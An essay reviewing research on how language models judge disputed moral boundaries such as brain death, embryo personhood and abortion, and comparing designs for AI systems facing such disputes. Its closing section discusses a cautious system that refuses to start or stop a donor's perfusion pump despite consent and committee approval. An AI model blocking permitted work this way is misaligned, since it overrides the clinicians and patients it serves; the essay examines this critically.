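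Neither a remark about the weather nor the placement of the instructions should affect who is to blame. A persuasive remark such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" might, because it is some evidence about the narrator's habits. Yet the persuasive remarks changed fewer than half as many verdicts as the new narration, which added no evidence.

The models also reacted oddly to some persuasive remarks. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when the story ended with him saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong.

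Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect of narration to the change in point of view, but much of it may come from removing the forum's language. The first-person rewrites kept the narrator's point of view and mainly removed the forum's conventions, such as its standard closing question, yet they still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrites.

The 55% figure is less exact than the others because a model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories. Two people who sorted 100 of these replies agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when the question was whether a reply blamed the narrator, which was also where the models' replies differed most. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict and in 9.2% when given only the story. Benchmarks that ask for verdicts may therefore make models look much harsher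 than they are in ordinary use.

Verdicts on borderline cases were the least stable. Across the rewrites, verdicts changed 8.9% of the time when they blamed only the other party and 50.6% of the time when they blamed everyone. People's answers also depend on wording, but this instability means that one answer from a model is weak evidence of where its boundary lies.

### Changes that might justify a different answer

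A judge who ignored every change to a case would be a bad judge. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore made changes that psychologists know affect people. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The researchers could spell out that killing him would prevent greater loss of life, describe the hostages' terrified screams, or make the hostages the reader's own family. They measured

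shift = p(break the rule | changed case) − p(break the rule | original case)

for 22 models. Nearly all shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Such a shift has no effect on a yes-or-no answer if it moves the probability from 20% to 30%, but it reverses the answer if it moves the probability from 45% to 55%. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the original cases shifted about as much as the others.

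Whether they should have shifted depends on the change. On many moral views, a family tie is a new reason to act, but a description of screams adds little, since anyone can guess that hostages are frightened. The researchers did not test irrelevant additions, so some of the effect could be a reaction to any extra text. Random variation can't explain most of the effect, though, because it would shift answers in both directions.

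The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted in the same direction as the models', but family ties affected people most (12 points) and explicit consequences least (8 points), whereas consequences had the largest average effect on the models. GPT-4o-Mini matched people's answers on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, an older open model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes' shifts were closer to people's when the change concerned consequences or emotion. These comparisons are rough because they cover only 20 dilemmas, but they give developers a reason to test changed cases separately, since a model that agrees with people on familiar cases may not agree with them on changed ones.

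Developers may be able to adjust this sensitivity, though someone would still have to decide how much a family tie should count. In one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in the hidden states that separated changed cases from original ones. Adding it made the model react more strongly to context, and subtracting it made the model react less. These adjustments lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 1 to 3 percentage points.

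### What longer reasoning changes

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, first with this option off (or at its minimum) and then with it on. The majority verdict over three runs changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

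These percentages are hard to compare because the models did very different amounts of reasoning. Claude used 33 tokens per answer on average, roughly a sentence or two, while Qwen used 2,639. Claude's answers may have been stable only because it barely used the option to reason.

Without extended reasoning, the five models agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08). With reasoning on, an average of 6.7 of the 10 pairs of models agreed on those 21 scenarios, up from 5.4. This increase may not reflect progress on hard cases, because Madur had selected these scenarios for the models' disagreement about them, which made some increase likely on any second test. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed (from 0.78 to 0.79), which suggests that the models also began to disagree on some scenarios where they had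 been unanimous.

Reasoning changed the models' stated grounds more often than their verdicts. Each model named the ethical theory behind its answer, and the theory it named changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Developers who asked a model for its reasons to learn its criterion for "dead" might likewise find that the reasons changed while the answer stayed the same.

Nor does reasoning remove the effect of instructions. Four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed about 19% of their verdicts.

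### Steady answers can still be wrong

A model that calls every comatose patient dead will have a flip rate of zero, because its answer never changes, but it will be wrong about the law every time.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models whether someone should take a proposed action in each of 60 short medical ethics dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B each gave the same answer in all three runs on every case they answered. But Claude endorsed the action in 25 cases and Llama in 10, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 15. If those questions have right answers, one of the two models was consistently wrong on each of them.

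Pairs of models in this study agreed 79% of the time, but that doesn't show their answers were right either, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The researchers deliberately defined no correct answers and say that their results do not establish ethical correctness.

A model can get a worse flip rate because it represents a dispute faithfully. Suppose a model answers "dead" for the comatose patient 57% of the time, matching the share of the Ohio public who gave that answer. Two of its answers will then differ about half the time. A model that always gives the majority answer will look far more reliable, even though its answers contain less information about what people think. A better design would let the model report the 57% directly, then test whether that figure changes with the wording.

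### Ranking one wrong against another

Someone who weighs moral values should be able to put wrongs in order. If she thinks x is at least as bad as y, and y at least as bad as z, she should think x at least as bad as z:

x ≽ y and y ≽ z ⇒ x ≽ z

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for this property, called transitivity. Each set of choices paired seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and the model had to pick the worse of each pair. The researchers used 12 sets per model, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, and read the models' probabilities instead of sampling answers.

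In 60% of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers for all 21 pairs fit a single ranking of the seven wrongs. The model gave every answer in its ranking a probability of at least 90% in only 13% of the sets. A model that settled each pair by a coin toss would produce a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹), so the models' choices had a good deal of structure.

That structure depended heavily on which option came first. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking in 87% of comparisons. This count includes changes as small as two neighbouring wrongs swapping places, but some changes were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong with one order and as the second least bad with the other.

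When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much like most people's. For three of those four, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact. But averaging over both orders of the options is a reasonable way to cancel a preference for whichever comes first, so the average may still describe a real tendency. A hospital system, however, would receive a case in only one order, and its answer could differ from the average.

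A model could also reflect a divided public by drawing on several rankings, each internally consistent, but only 22% of the sets fit that description. The researchers tested the models without extended reasoning, which might have produced steadier choices.

### Larger models and the average American

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested how closely 21 models match people's moral judgments. Each model rated 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared these ratings with the averages from a 2015 survey, which he describes as nationally representative of the United States.

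The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in broadly the same order as people did. But they tended to judge cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and degrading acts more leniently. The gap was largest for disloyalty, such as an employee joking to competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, the larger and newer models' ratings were further from the human average.

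This last finding rests on a plot that compresses all the ratings into two dimensions, and Kirgis calls his results preliminary. The plot also averages people into a single point. Any individual American would be some distance from that point too, so it isn't clear that the models are unusual compared with individuals. The survey was already a decade old, so part of the gap could come from changes in American opinion.

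One explanation is that more capable models judge better than the average person. The majority can be wrong, as the example of slavery shows, but the ratings contain no independent evidence that disloyalty matters less than most people think. If capability were leading models towards the truth, models from different developers would probably converge, but Kirgis found that they clustered by developer. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) did find very similar priorities across models, with care and fairness at the top, though similar training text could also explain this.

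The gap may also be a side effect of training. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward. A model trained to value honesty might excuse the joking employee without learning anything about how much loyalty matters. The clustering by developer fits this explanation, but Kirgis could not trace the differences to any stage of training.

The models may instead have learned the values of a narrower group. *From Stability to Inconsistency* reports that the models' priorities roughly match those of Western, educated, rich countries, and *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models took a fairly liberal view and understated differences between cultures. A Western bias alone cannot explain why the models differ from the American average, because Americans are part of that group. A bias towards American liberals could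 explain it, since liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do.

That description best fits the direction of the gap. It is also compatible with the bias being a side effect of training, which would explain how it arose. The bias matters for personhood because Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to regard an embryo as a person with rights. A model with a liberal profile might lean towards the Democrats' view on this too, but Kirgis's survey did not include that question.

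### Direct questions about death and personhood

Few tests seem to ask models directly whether a brain-dead patient is dead or whether an embryo is a person. In a fairly close example, *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders*, Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita (2025) asked two ChatGPT models 57 questions about conditions such as the vegetative state, worded as if a patient's relative were asking. But the questions concerned clinical facts, diagnosis and treatment, and reviewers scored the answers for accuracy, so a model could answer them all correctly whether or not it treated the patient as a person.

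Researchers have done more work on animals. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already given to people. In one group of dilemmas, the model had to choose which of two sinking boats to save. The models nearly always saved one human over a group of dogs or pigs, even a group of 100, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults did.

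In other dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee had the same fatal illness, and there was only enough medicine for one. The descriptions stated how much cognitive capacity each had.

| Cognitive capacity | People's choice | Models' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | human | no preference (all seven) |
| Human's higher | human | human (six of seven) |
| Chimpanzee's higher | human | chimpanzee (five of seven), no preference (two) |

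The models' answers fit the view that moral standing depends on mental capacities, while people's answers suggest that being human matters in itself. This comparison is the closest we have to a test of which sense of "person" the models apply. The difference could matter for patients with severe brain damage, because a model that ranked a vegetative patient by cognitive capacity alone would put her below a healthy chimpanzee.

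That inference may not hold. The descriptions emphasised cognitive capacity and little else, and Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that models might respond similarly to any feature emphasised in a prompt. "No preference" is also the natural choice for a model that has learned to avoid taking sides, though this can't explain why five models chose the cleverer chimpanzee.

Of the statements that treated animals as mere resources, the models also recognised 86% as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. A model can evidently apply a moral label without making the judgment intended by the people who coined it. The models' judgments followed Western custom, condemning fur more often than meat.

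On whether AI systems could be persons, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) mentions MORU, a benchmark of moral reasoning about humans and digital minds. The paper notes that similar tests on animal welfare score what models write, not what they would do if they could act. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering models to claim consciousness made their answers to a US social survey more like people's. Training that changes how a model talks about itself could therefore also change its judgments about which beings have minds.

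### Developers' rules and answers on abortion

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution include rules for disputed political questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that the December 2025 version of the Model Spec covered political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". In a November 2025 post on political even-handedness, Anthropic scored its own and competing models on whether they treated opposing sides alike and how often they refused to answer. Neither the Model Spec nor the post covered what a model should do after inferring a user's politics. Later versions may differ.

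Timoneda tested the models on that point. In scripted conversations, a user revealed a view on abortion, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined to give its own view, even if it described both sides at length.

When asked about the legality of abortion, GPT-5.5 refused to take a position only 7% of the time. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The five other systems refused 76% to 100% of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% to everyone else. All six systems readily gave opinions about pineapple on pizza, so their refusals on abortion were not due to an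 inability to take sides.

GPT-5.5's behaviour fits the heading that no topic is off limits, but it is less clear whether it fits the one about having no agenda. A system that shifts its answers towards each user's views doesn't promote a single position, but it also doesn't give everyone the same answer. Claude's answers to conservatives leaned both ways, so it did not simply agree with them, but it treated the two sides differently when deciding whom to answer.

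The audit doesn't show whether any of these systems counts a fetus as a person, because it asked about the law, and people who call a fetus a person can still disagree about abortion. A rule of neutrality also wouldn't settle how a system should treat every disputed boundary because, as Timoneda points out, developers who write such rules must decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Five of the six systems gave every kind of user firm answers on climate change and Nazism. Brain death would be harder to classify, since US law treats the question as settled but some families who face it do not.

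## What a system can do where the boundary stays disputed

An AI system that controls a brain-dead patient's ventilator has to keep it running or switch it off, even though philosophers still disagree about what counts as death. Developers could make the system follow local law, report the range of views, go by the patient's own convictions, refer the case to people, or err on the side of treating the patient as alive. Human institutions already do something like each of these. Researchers have tested parts of some of these approaches on AI systems, mostly in settings far simpler than a hospital.

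### Following the local rule

The simplest option is to give the system the local law, either in its instructions or through training on rulings that apply it. Hospitals already work this way. An American doctor who thinks brain-dead patients are alive can still follow state law and record them as dead. The approach works best where the law is clear and its opponents accept its authority. Families know in advance what the system will do, and they can ask a court or legislature to change the rule.

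But local law can be unjust, and a system that followed the law of a slaveholding state would have treated people as property. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that governing a territory does not give anyone the right to use AI there however they choose, even oppressively. He adds that societies with decent but different principles still come into conflict, and that advanced AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet.

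A defender can reply that developers could add a few universal limits, such as never helping to kill a conscious adult who wants to live. That deals with the worst laws, but not with embryos or brain death, because people who would accept the same limits disagree about whether they cover these cases. Gabriel's point about dividing AI by country matters less here, since a patient is only in one place at a time. When Jahi McMath's family moved her from California to New Jersey, a system could have switched from one state's law to the other's.

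Developers would also have to check that the system really applies the rule. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined how well models adopt the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the policy. A hospital that checked only the answers might not notice that its system was using age and diagnosis instead of the legal criteria.

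A system that only followed the law would sometimes have no answer. For example, no US law determines when a stem-cell embryo model becomes an embryo.

### Reporting the range of views

Instead of taking a side, a system could describe the disagreement. Research on systems that represent conflicting values is known as pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions:

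- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.)
- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as a religion or an ethical theory.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

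If someone asked whether a brain-dead patient is dead, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the main accounts of death. A steerable model told to follow Rabbi Bleich's interpretation of Jewish law would answer "alive". A distributional model matched to the Ohio survey would answer "dead" about 86% of the time.

The distributional version is useful for predicting surveys but would be a terrible way to decide whether to switch off a ventilator. A system that switched off the ventilators of 86 in every 100 brain-dead patients, chosen at random, would match public opinion but satisfy neither those who favour switching them off nor those who oppose it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over a model's behaviour.

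The Overton version is better for giving advice, for example to a family that wants to understand a diagnosis. The President's Council on Bioethics did something similar in 2008, when it published the majority's defence of brain death along with the doubts of dissenting members.

Presenting a range of views risks false balance, depending on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would accept it. The second condition could admit popular mistakes, such as the belief that brain-dead patients can still hear, which 28% of respondents in Ohio held. But Sorensen and colleagues treat questions separately if their answers can be conclusively verified. A system could therefore state the medical facts plainly and present a range of views on whether the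 patient is dead.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models from 2024 and 2025 covered people's views. They recruited 1,208 Americans, each of whom wrote short opinions on three of 60 questions, voted on other participants' statements and rated how well each model's answer represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to sort people into viewpoints. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for one question is

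coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, participants held six distinct viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33. The eight models' average scores across all the questions ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the models covered it, the score was still only 0.69. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the models did worse than a hypothetical model that covered only the most common viewpoint.

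These scores may make the models look worse than they are. Someone who reads a fair and accurate summary of six conflicting positions may not feel that it mostly represents her own, and a family in an intensive care unit might not want six accounts of death. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read.

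*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a model to cover more values when answering health questions. One was to ask it for diverse perspectives. In the other, the main model summarised comments from several models representing different communities. Asking directly worked better. With ChatGPT as the main model, the answers covered 32% of the relevant values, compared with 18% for the summaries. The models were small or old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives without help from other models.

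Models may also leave out views that the user seems likely to reject. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models presented a narrower range of views once a user's belief was revealed. A family that mentioned its religion could therefore get a less complete explanation than one that didn't.

Even with a perfect summary of the dispute, someone still has to decide whether to keep the ventilator running. Supporters of this approach can answer that the decision belongs to doctors, families and courts, and that the system should only inform them. That is a good answer for a chatbot, but not for a system that controls the equipment.

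### Letting the affected person decide

A system could also follow the model of New Jersey's religious exemption. It would apply a default definition of death unless the patient had recorded a different conviction, which it would honour within legal limits. This works best for an adult who wrote down her view before she became ill and whose choice places little burden on other people. People who could never agree on one definition might still accept a rule that lets each person choose.

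The system would need to know what the patient herself believed. Guessing from her religion or background is risky, even if a model's overall predictions look accurate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example of a population with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that half the population will choose A, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Even a model with the right figures would misjudge the 20% in each group who disagree with their group's majority, if it guessed each person's choice from their group.

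Inferring a person's values from a few of her choices may not work. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, showed models examples of a person's choices between kidney patients and found that the models did not recover that person's preferences. A written statement of her values would be much safer. A relative's testimony is less reliable, since people often apply a different standard to a relative's death than to their own.

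Other people may object that continuing treatment harms them. A brain-dead patient's intensive care bed could save someone else, and her organs could save several people. Legislators can reduce this harm by limiting how long treatment continues, as California does by requiring only a reasonable period of accommodation. But they also have to decide which convictions to honour. New Jersey accepts religious objections but not philosophical ones, which is hard to defend if the aim is to respect what people deeply believe about death.

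The approach fails when the one affected has never had any convictions, as with an embryo. Someone who thinks the embryo is a person will object that letting its parents decide isn't neutral, because parents don't normally get to decide whether their child counts as a person.

Tests of steerable models show whether a model can adopt a perspective on request, but no experiment seems to have tested whether a system can apply patients' own definitions of death. Using those definitions in AI systems therefore remains a proposal.

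### Noticing that a concept no longer fits

A system could also look for cases that its concept was never meant to cover. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues call this concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), opens with an imagined police AI that has learned that people die when their hearts stop. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing many deaths. The researchers call it "model splintering" when features that once went together, such as a stopped heart and a decaying brain, no longer occur together. They want AI systems to extend the old concept while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

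Franklin and colleagues' example makes this look easier than it is, because a transplant patient who is walking about the next day is obviously alive, and everyone agrees on how to extend the concept. With a brain-dead patient, people disagree about which part of the old meaning to keep. The researchers write that we now generally define death as brain death, but that definition came out of a long dispute, and a machine could not have inferred it from the old cases.

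In concept extrapolation, a system finds several concepts that fit its training data, then uses further information to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) presents such a method for images and text. It trains a set of classifiers that all do well on the original data but give different answers on new inputs. A small number of extra labels can then be enough to select one. Such a system could detect that a heartbeat rule and a brain-function rule classify a patient on a ventilator differently.

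*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. The researchers then moved the coin. Their system explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and identified both possible goals. One version pursued the average of the two. In another, a person picked which of two pictures showed the intended goal.

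| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both possible goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked | 71.70% |

A single human choice therefore helped a good deal, although the system still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. But the game had only two plausible goals, and its designers knew which one they wanted. A coin and a wall are also much easier to tell apart in a picture than two abstract concepts of death. The version that pursued both goals also depended on the goals being compatible. A player can go right and pick up the coin on the way, but a surgeon can't both remove a heart and leave it in place. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, which presents a method for learning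 several concepts that agree on the training data but disagree on new inputs.

A language model would also have to recognise when to hand over a decision. Dickerson and colleagues asked models to choose between two kidney patients and let them flip a coin instead. The models seldom did, and they seldom declined to choose when the researchers replaced the coin with reasons such as "I need more information". The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had used the coin. The models began to use it too, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

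Those figures may make the models look worse than they are. The models saw descriptions of the patients but were not trying to predict a known individual's responses, and people's indecision was spread fairly evenly over the comparisons. If people flipped a coin at random 25% of the time, a model that did the same would miss 75% of their coin flips. The experiment is better evidence that models can't predict one person's indecision than that they can't recognise a divisive case. Models trained directly on whether annotators had disagreed about arguments were much better at recognising divisive cases.

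Someone still has to decide the cases that the system refers. Hospitals have ethics committees, and the US transplant network asked its own to examine regional perfusion. Referral works best when a kind of case is new and not urgent, as with embryo models, which a committee could discuss for months.

The committee's members may disagree just as the annotators did. Gabriel argues that even someone who found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into AI would impose her values on them. He therefore responds to such disagreement by looking for fair principles that people can accept for different reasons. These might come from human rights, which have support in many traditions, or from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in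 society.

Both ideas depend on who counts as a person. Nearly everyone accepts a right to life, but people disagree about whether embryos have it. Gabriel himself warns that agreement on a principle may hide disagreement about whom it applies to. Anyone using the veil has to decide whether the people behind it might turn out to be embryos. A fair procedure may therefore be more useful than a fair principle. The British Parliament adopted the 14-day limit on embryo research without settling whether an embryo is a person, and opponents could keep arguing and voting against it.

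### Erring on one side

A system might not need to know exactly where personhood begins if it could recognise things that are definitely not persons. Yudkowsky proposed such a test because an AI system that tries to predict people might build models of them so detailed that the models are themselves persons, then delete millions of them as it improves its predictions. The test would have to permit harmless models but never one that is a person.

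| | Test answers "not a person" | Test answers "might be a person" |
|---|---|---|
| It is a person | must never happen | correct |
| It is not a person | correct | acceptable, but wasteful |

Criminal courts also treat their two possible mistakes differently, by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict but not to acquit. The closest medical example is Winslow's view that putrefaction was the only sure sign of death. A doctor who waited for it would never bury a living patient but would leave many corpses unburied for days.

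A test that always returned "might be a person" would never wrongly clear a person, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test could clear most models and that slower ones could examine the rest. He allowed a model through if any one test cleared it, which is safe only if every test never clears a person. If each of ten tests wrongly cleared 1% of persons, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly clear 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

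Proving that a test never classifies a person as a nonperson requires knowing something about what a person is. Yudkowsky replied that we would need to understand consciousness only well enough to know when it is absent. This seems right for easy cases, since people who disagree about embryos can agree that a pocket calculator is not a person. It helps much less with embryo models, where people would want to use the test. Yudkowsky said he had no useful test, and the idea remains a proposal.

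### The arithmetic of caution

A less absolute version of caution compares the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the chance that a patient is alive. Suppose that treating a living patient as dead is 99 times as bad as treating a dead patient as alive. The expected cost of treating her as dead is 99p, and the expected cost of treating her as alive is 1 − p. The system should treat her as dead only if

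99p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/100

So it should act only when the chance that she is alive is below 1%. In general, the threshold is B/(A + B), where A is the harm of wrongly treating her as dead and B is the harm of wrongly treating her as alive.

The share of survey respondents who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is right, so it should not be used for p. In Ohio, 13.8% of respondents did not call the brain-dead patient dead. If that were the chance that she was alive, the system would have to treat every such patient as living. Suppose that 86 of 100 annotators answer "dead" and 14 answer "alive", and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand.

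| Assumption about the annotators | Chance that the patient is alive |
|---|---|
| They judge independently, and each is right 60% of the time | almost zero |
| They judge independently, and each is right 40% of the time | almost 100% |
| The majority all repeat one textbook that is right 60% of the time, and the rest guess | 40% |

In the first row, the odds in favour of "dead" are (0.6/0.4)^(86 − 14), or about five trillion to one. The second row reverses them. The votes are the same throughout, so the system can't determine from the votes alone whether it is below the 1% threshold.

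If the annotators agree on every medical fact but mean different things by "dead", it isn't clear what p is the probability of. Some philosophers would have the system assign probabilities to moral views instead. It might give an 80% chance to the view that brain death is death and 20% to the view that life continues until circulation stops. Gabriel objects that anyone who used such numbers would still have to justify them to people who chose different ones. In practice, the most cautious view given more than a negligible chance would also nearly always determine the system's decision. With a threshold of 1%, giving the circulation view even a 2% chance would be enough to stop all organ donation after brain death.

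The ratio of 99 to 1 also assumes that keeping a dead patient on a ventilator does little harm. If instead her organs would save three people who would otherwise die, and each death is as bad as wrongly treating her as dead, then B is 3 × 99 = 297, and the threshold rises from 1% to 297/396, or 75%. The same calculation would then allow surgeons to take her organs even if there were a 74% chance that she was alive.

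The dead donor rule forbids this trade. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist this kind of adding up, and suggests it may be difficult to guarantee that systems that learn by maximising a reward will respect them. Developers could impose a fixed limit, such as never removing organs if p is above 1%, whatever the benefit to others. Some people on the waiting list would then die because of a small chance that a donor was alive.

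### One donor under five designs

The choice between these designs matters most when a new procedure leaves little time for discussion. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run the pump for regional perfusion, and the system's rule is that it must never kill a person. The hospital is in a state that has adopted the UDDA, and the national policy of November 2026 is in force. A donor's heart has stopped, and her doctors have waited five minutes and declared her dead. The surgeon has clamped, cut and drained the arteries to her brain, and asks the system to start the pump, which may make her heart beat again.

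| Design | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Follow the local rule | starts the pump, if it treats the national policy as settling the matter |
| Report the range of views | explains the dispute to the family beforehand and leaves the pump to the surgeon |
| Go by the donor's convictions | starts the pump if she had agreed to this procedure |
| Refer the case | waits, unless a legitimate body has already approved the procedure |
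| Err on one side | does not start the pump |

An instruction to follow the local rule is ambiguous here. The national transplant network's policy permits the procedure, but Capron and Glazier have argued that it does not fit US legal standards for death. A system that followed the network's policy and one that followed their reading of the law would give opposite answers.

The donor's convictions may not settle it either. She may have agreed to donate without hearing of perfusion or considering whether a beating heart would mean she was alive. Doctors could ask her family, but they would be guessing too. The design would work well if donors had to consent specifically to perfusion, which would require someone to explain the dispute to them first.

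Referring the case to a committee is impractical once a patient's heart has stopped, because the organs are deteriorating. The committee would have to decide about the procedure in advance, as the transplant network's board did. But the board voted without public comment, so a critic could accept referral in principle and still deny that the board decided fairly.

Caution gives the strangest result, because a cautious system could refuse both to begin the procedure and to let the surgeon finish it. Before the pump starts, the safest choice for the donor is to leave it off, although someone waiting for a heart may die. If another operator starts the pump anyway and the donor's heart begins to beat, the older heart-and-lung rule might count her as alive. A system that took this rule seriously would then refuse to stop the pump, because stopping it might kill her.

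Developers can combine the other four designs fairly easily. A hospital could explain the dispute to possible donors, record their convictions, ask a committee about new procedures in advance and otherwise follow the law. The system would then start the pump if the donor had agreed to perfusion and the committee had approved it. Caution is harder to add, because if the system must stop whenever any serious view implies that the donor might be alive, her consent and the committee's approval make no difference.
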